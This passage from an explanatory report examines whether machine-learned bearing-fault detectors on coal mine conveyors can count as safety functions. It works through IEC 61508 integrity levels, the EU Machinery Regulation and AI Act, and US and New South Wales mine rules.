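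Other engineers reply that the simple devices react late. A gas sensor responds only once something is burning or smouldering, and a slip switch is unlikely to detect one seized roller among thousands. A sound or vibration detector might find that roller while its bearing is still wearing out. If the safety plan doesn't include that warning, the mine has less reason to maintain the detector or answer its alarms at night.

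Simple devices fail too. NSW Resources Regulator's *Fire risk and lifelines on underground coal mine conveyor belts* reports on inspections of eight mines in the second half of 2019. All eight had some form of monitoring. Wander switches should trip when a belt drifts sideways, but inspectors found some that would not have detected the belt rubbing on the structure. Some carbon monoxide monitors were badly placed for detecting a fire early. Safe to Work reports that wander switches also failed to trip when a belt drifted onto a grease line at the New South Wales mine where a fire restarted after three days.

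These failures weaken the case for relying on simple devices alone, but supporters of a learned detector still need a number to show that it is reliable.

### Safety integrity levels

A safety function is an action that equipment must perform to keep risk acceptable. The usual limits on how often one may fail come from IEC 61508, an International Electrotechnical Commission standard for electrical and electronic systems that carry out safety functions. The standard has four safety integrity levels. For a function needed no more than about once a year, each level limits the probability of failure on demand, the chance that the function doesn't work when needed.

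| Level | Probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to below 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.001 to below 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.0001 to below 0.001 |
| 4 | 0.00001 to below 0.0001 |

A detector that misses 10% of faults has a probability of failure of 0.1, which is outside level 1. Failures elsewhere between the fault and the stopped belt add to this. If the sensors or network are also down 2% of the time, the probability of failure rises to 1 − 0.9 × 0.98 = 0.118. With the same outages, a detector that misses 8% of faults would just reach level 1, at 0.098. If the relay that stops the belt also fails one time in a hundred, the probability rises to 0.107, which is outside level 1 again. For level 2, the combined probability of failure must be below 0.01.

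A simple switch can reach these levels because its main random failure is sticking, and a fitter can find a stuck switch by testing it. If a switch sticks λ times a year on average and the fitter tests it every T years, a stuck switch goes unnoticed for about half the interval, so

probability of failure on demand ≈ λT / 2

The table applies this to a switch that sticks once in 20 years.

| Time between tests | Probability of failure | Level by this measure |
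|---|---|---|
| One month | 0.002 | 2 |
| One year | 0.025 | 1 |
| Five years | about 0.12 | None |

So "proven reliability" depends on someone doing the tests. The formula also assumes that the device is installed sensibly. A wander switch mounted where the drifting belt never touches it will always miss the drift, even if the fitter checks its contacts often.

The requirement is harder to meet when the function is needed often. The standard then limits dangerous failures per hour, and level 1 allows fewer than one in 100,000 hours, or about one in 11 years. In the invented mine, 1,000 bearings fail every year. If a detector were the only means of catching them and missed 10%, it would fail 100 times a year. Railways also use hourly limits. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* cites the Copenhagen Metro, where the doors need level 3 and the interlocking, which keeps trains off conflicting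 routes, needs level 4. The paper equates level 4 with one failure in 100,000 years.

### Why learned models fit the standard badly

Part of the difficulty is that IEC 61508 treats random and systematic failures differently, as *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (2024) explains. The standard sets a maximum permissible probability for random faults, such as a worn contact. Systematic errors are mistakes in the design or software that are present from the start, so the standard prescribes working methods that should prevent them.

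For ordinary software, those methods are demanding but clear. An engineer writes down a requirement, such as "stop the belt if the probe reads more than 85 °C", and reviewers trace it to particular lines of code and to tests. Engineers train a network on bearing sounds because nobody can write down what every failing bearing sounds like, so reviewers have no such requirements to trace. No single weight is responsible for a given output, and retraining can change all the weights, so the old test results may no longer apply.

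A learned detector's missed faults are mostly systematic, meaning that the model makes the same mistake whenever it is given the same recording. Testing it every month instead of every year therefore doesn't reduce its miss rate, though it would for a switch that can stick.

Duplication helps less too. Two independent switches that each fail one time in ten will fail together one time in a hundred. Two copies of one model working from the same microphone will miss the same bearings, so the pair still fails one time in ten. If p is the miss rate of each detector and β is the share of misses that they have in common, a common approximation for the pair is

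βp + ((1 − β)p)²

If each detector misses a tenth of faults (p = 0.1) and half of those misses are common to both, the two together miss 5.25% of faults. Adding the second detector therefore roughly halves the misses. It would cut them tenfold if the two detectors' misses were independent. A second detector that uses a different kind of sensor would probably have fewer misses in common with the first.

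The ISO/IEC technical report TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence* (2024), covers three uses: AI inside a safety function, a conventional safety function that guards equipment controlled by AI, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. It surveys risks and methods but doesn't set requirements. It proposes sorting AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and check class I software with the existing safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, and no known set of methods is yet enough for class III.

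A draft of the next edition of IEC 61508 uses these classes. According to *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, a page from the British standards body BSI, the draft applies to class I software, and to class II software only together with another document, ISO/IEC TS 22440. Safety levels can still apply to the hardware that runs software of any class, so a supplier could truthfully advertise a level 2 computer even if the network running on it has no safety level.

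A logistic regression on a few envelope features might come close to class I because an engineer can read its weights, but a deep network on raw sound probably can't. In Bauler and colleagues' test on pulley bearings, logistic regression performed almost as well as the best model, so choosing the model that is easier to check may reduce performance only slightly. However, logistic regression raised far too many false alarms to be trusted with stopping a belt.

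*Taming Silent Failures* (2025), written for the car industry, proposes leaving the network unchanged and adding a simpler, verifiable monitor around it. When the monitor detects that the network has failed, it puts the system into a safe state. On a conveyor, such a monitor could check that a bearing's temperature reading rises after the belt starts and that each microphone still picks up the belt. If a check failed, the software would mark that stretch as unmonitored, and the mine would send an inspector. These checks would catch dead sensors and perhaps unfamiliar noise, but not the most important miss, a failing bearing whose recording looks ordinary.

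None of the successor documents is final. *Artificial intelligence*, from the German standards body DIN, lists the first part of TS 22440, which will contain the requirements, as a project that began in February 2025. Voting on a committee draft of the third part, which gives examples of application, closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*. The new edition of IEC 61508 is further along. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026) gives 13 November 2026 as the close of voting, and The 61508 Association expects publication in early 2027, according to its *Standards Development*. Until then the 2010 edition remains current. A supplier who wants a safety level for a deep network today has a good description of the problem but no finished requirements to meet.

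### What European law requires

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027. It defines a safety function as one meant to carry out a protective measure against a risk, where failure could increase that risk. A safety component is a part, which can be software, that fulfils such a function, is sold separately and would endanger people if it failed.

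The regulation has a category for safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". A similar category covers machines that have such a system built in, but applies only to that system. A European Parliament summary lists these among six categories that require third-party assessment. The third party is a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has approved for the task.

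Ordinary logic units for safety functions are in a less strictly regulated group. According to draft minutes of the EU's Machinery Expert Group (2026), their manufacturers can declare compliance themselves if they fully apply harmonised standards, which are standards the EU has formally linked to a law, and those standards cover all the requirements. IEC 61508 is not a harmonised standard, as the consultancy Gofore (2025) notes, so following it doesn't entitle manufacturers to declare compliance themselves.

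Most fault detectors stop learning before installation, and the regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". The testing company Intertek (2025) argues that the term covers these frozen models too, because their behaviour still came from learning. Intertek sells AI assurance services, so it would benefit from a broad reading. The regulation's wording is ambiguous. Its reference to machine learning fits any trained model, but other passages mention a "learning phase" and the "intended evolution" of a machine's behaviour, which suggest a system that keeps changing.

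The European Commission is preparing a non-binding guide that should help. By November 2026 it had published four chapters, none on AI. The editorial group had not yet fully approved the draft on AI safety functions, according to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. A cautious manufacturer would plan to involve a notified body even if its model is frozen.

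European Union technical requirements limit how a detector may keep learning. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules, even during a learning phase, if the change could lead to a hazardous situation. If the detector had a safety function, this rule would apply to the rolling retraining that Nam and colleagues propose, in which the detector could come to treat a slowly failing bearing as normal. Software-based safety systems must also be able to record data on their safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer must make it possible for users to test safety functions where appropriate. One way to test a detector would be to place a worn roller in a safe test position.

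The EU's AI Act is a separate law, which the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended in July 2026 to change how it treats machines. Under the new definition, an AI system is a safety component if its provider intends it to protect people or property from harm, or if its failure would endanger them. Systems that only optimise performance, make services more efficient or add convenience don't count, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. A maintenance detector will often fall under this exception. But whatever its provider intended, it is a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety, and that depends partly on what the mine has stopped doing since it bought the system.

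The AI Act treats a machine's safety component as high-risk only if the product must also undergo third-party assessment. A detector's status under both laws may therefore depend on the undefined term "self-evolving".

The amendment also postponed the duties for high-risk AI in products to 2 August 2028 and took machinery out of most of the AI Act. The Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by the same date. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French organisation concerned with occupational risks, explains that the obligations remain, but that a manufacturer should in principle need only one conformity assessment. How strict the requirements will be depends on texts that the Commission has yet to adopt. In the meantime, IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* quotes a provision that lets manufacturers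 use standards written for the AI Act to show compliance.

### Mine rules in the United States and New South Wales

European product law mainly concerns whoever makes or sells the detector, while mine safety rules concern the operator and the roller. The American rule 30 CFR 75.1731, in the text given by J. J. Keller's *Maintenance of belt conveyors and belt conveyor entries* (2026), requires underground coal mines to repair or replace damaged rollers immediately if they pose a fire hazard. Mines must also repair or replace other damaged rollers, but the rule doesn't require them to do so immediately. It also requires mines to keep belts aligned so that they don't rub on the structure.

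This affects even a detector that only schedules repairs. An alarm doesn't prove that a roller is damaged, but somebody has to inspect the roller promptly, because one that is a fire hazard can't be left until next month's planned stop. A high false-alarm rate therefore leads to many inspections of undamaged rollers.

Other rules cover fire detection. MSHA's list for underground coal mines has separate entries for slippage and sequence switches, automatic fire warning devices and atmospheric monitoring systems. A bearing detector wouldn't replace any of them because it does a different job.

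The New South Wales (NSW) Resources Regulator (2025) tells operators they must have systems to identify and change defective rollers. The advice followed an incident in which an operator stopped a belt and doused a return roller with water. A learned detector could be one such system. But the advice also tells workers to inspect for piled-up material, failing idlers and rubbing belts, and a detector trained on bearings covers only part of that list.

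NSW Resources Regulator's *Weekly incident summary week ending 5 December 2025* (2025) also warns operators not to rely only on fire detection and suppression, which limit the harm from a fire but don't make one less likely. The warning seems to concern mobile plant such as trucks and loaders, but the reasoning applies to conveyors too. It is a point in favour of the learned detector, because a bearing alarm comes before there is a fire and lets a crew remove a source of ignition by changing the roller, something a gas sensor doesn't do.

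The regulator's 2019 inspections show how that advantage gets lost. Inspectors found rollers already tagged as defective that the mine hadn't dealt with in the time set by its own response plan. A better detector would have made little difference to those rollers. The inspectors shut down three belts, which had problems such as rollers running in fine coal or wrapped in belt fibre.

### One idler detector, two uses

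Suppose a mine has 10,000 idlers and a detector that scores each one daily. The two columns below assume the same software and sensors and differ only in the effect of an alarm.

| | Alarm creates a work order | Alarm stops the belt |
|---|---|---|
| Safety function under the Machinery Regulation | Probably not, if other protection stays in place | Yes, if the stop is there to protect people |
| Notified body | No | Yes, if "self-evolving" covers the model |
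| IEC 61508 | Not needed | The whole chain, from sensor to stopped belt, needs a level |
| Effect of a miss | Patrols and other devices remain | The protection fails |
| Effect of a false alarm | A fitter checks a good roller | Production stops |

For the work orders, a false-alarm rate of 1% means about 100 good rollers to check each day. That is a burden, but crews could combine the checks with their normal rounds. The same rate would be far too high for the belt stop. If the mine accepts one false stop a month, the false-alarm rate has to be about 1 in 300,000 checks. Under the bell-curve model used earlier for the pulley detector, the detector would then catch about 1% of faults per check. Catching 90% at the same false-alarm rate would take an AUROC of about 0.99998.

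This comparison is somewhat unfair, because a stop function only has to detect a roller that is about to start a fire, which is much easier than detecting early wear. But a mine that waits for severe damage loses the early warning that was the reason for using a learned detector. A cheap heat sensor close to the roller might then work just as well, and it would be far easier to certify.

Stopping the belt isn't always enough either. In the Australian fire described earlier, a roller was burning after the crew switched off the conveyor, so someone would still have to go there with water.

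Most mines would do better with an arrangement between those in the two columns. The learned alarm sends an inspector at once if the score is high and creates a work order if it is moderate, while simple devices still stop the belt. The software may add an inspection or a stop but can never cancel or delay one that another device has triggered. If the detector misses a fault, the mine is no worse off than it was without the detector, provided it keeps its patrols.

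If a manager later drops the night patrol because the detector "covers it", the detector takes on a safety role that its supplier never intended and no one has assessed, while the contract and user manual still describe a maintenance aid. A mine that connects the alarm to its own stop circuit may also take on a manufacturer's duties, because the Machinery Regulation treats anyone who makes a product within its scope for their own use as a manufacturer.

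### Evidence for safety credit

A claim for safety credit should begin with a description of the function that is narrow enough to test, such as "identifies a seized carrying idler on conveyor 4 within ten minutes, at any load, and alerts the control room". "Detects bearing faults" is too vague. Stating a time limit also makes it possible to check whether the warning leaves enough time to act.

The mine then needs confirmed faults of that kind from its own conveyors or very similar ones, including faults that someone found without the detector's help. To show a miss rate below 10%, it needs 29 independent faults without a miss, as calculated earlier. Reserving two of those ten percentage points for outages raises the requirement to 36, and level 2 would take more than 299. The mine could collect this many idler faults, but almost certainly not this many drive pulley faults.

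The detector's misses also have to be compared with those of the other layers of protection. Suppose patrols overlook 20 failing rollers in a year and the detector catches 12 of them. It misses 40% of those rollers, even if it misses only 10% of all failing rollers, and the risk assessment should use the 40% rate. A mine can measure this rate by having inspectors write down their findings before they see the detector's alarms.

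Other records should show how often sensors and the network were down, how long crews took to respond, and whether the stop relay worked in each test. All of this evidence applies to one version of the model, so after an update, engineers should run the new version on the stored recordings of confirmed faults.

A mine can give a detector partial credit for reducing risk. A detector that caught ten faults out of ten could still have a miss rate of 26%. If its misses are independent of the patrols' misses, that rate would support a claim that it cuts the remaining risk by a factor of nearly four. This is less than level 1 requires, and the BSI draft excludes a single system that meets the tolerable risk on its own with less than level 1 performance. But a mine could use the figure in its own risk assessment, for example to decide which stretches to walk less often. It should reduce patrols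 one stretch at a time, and bring back full patrols on any stretch where the worn test roller stops raising alarms.
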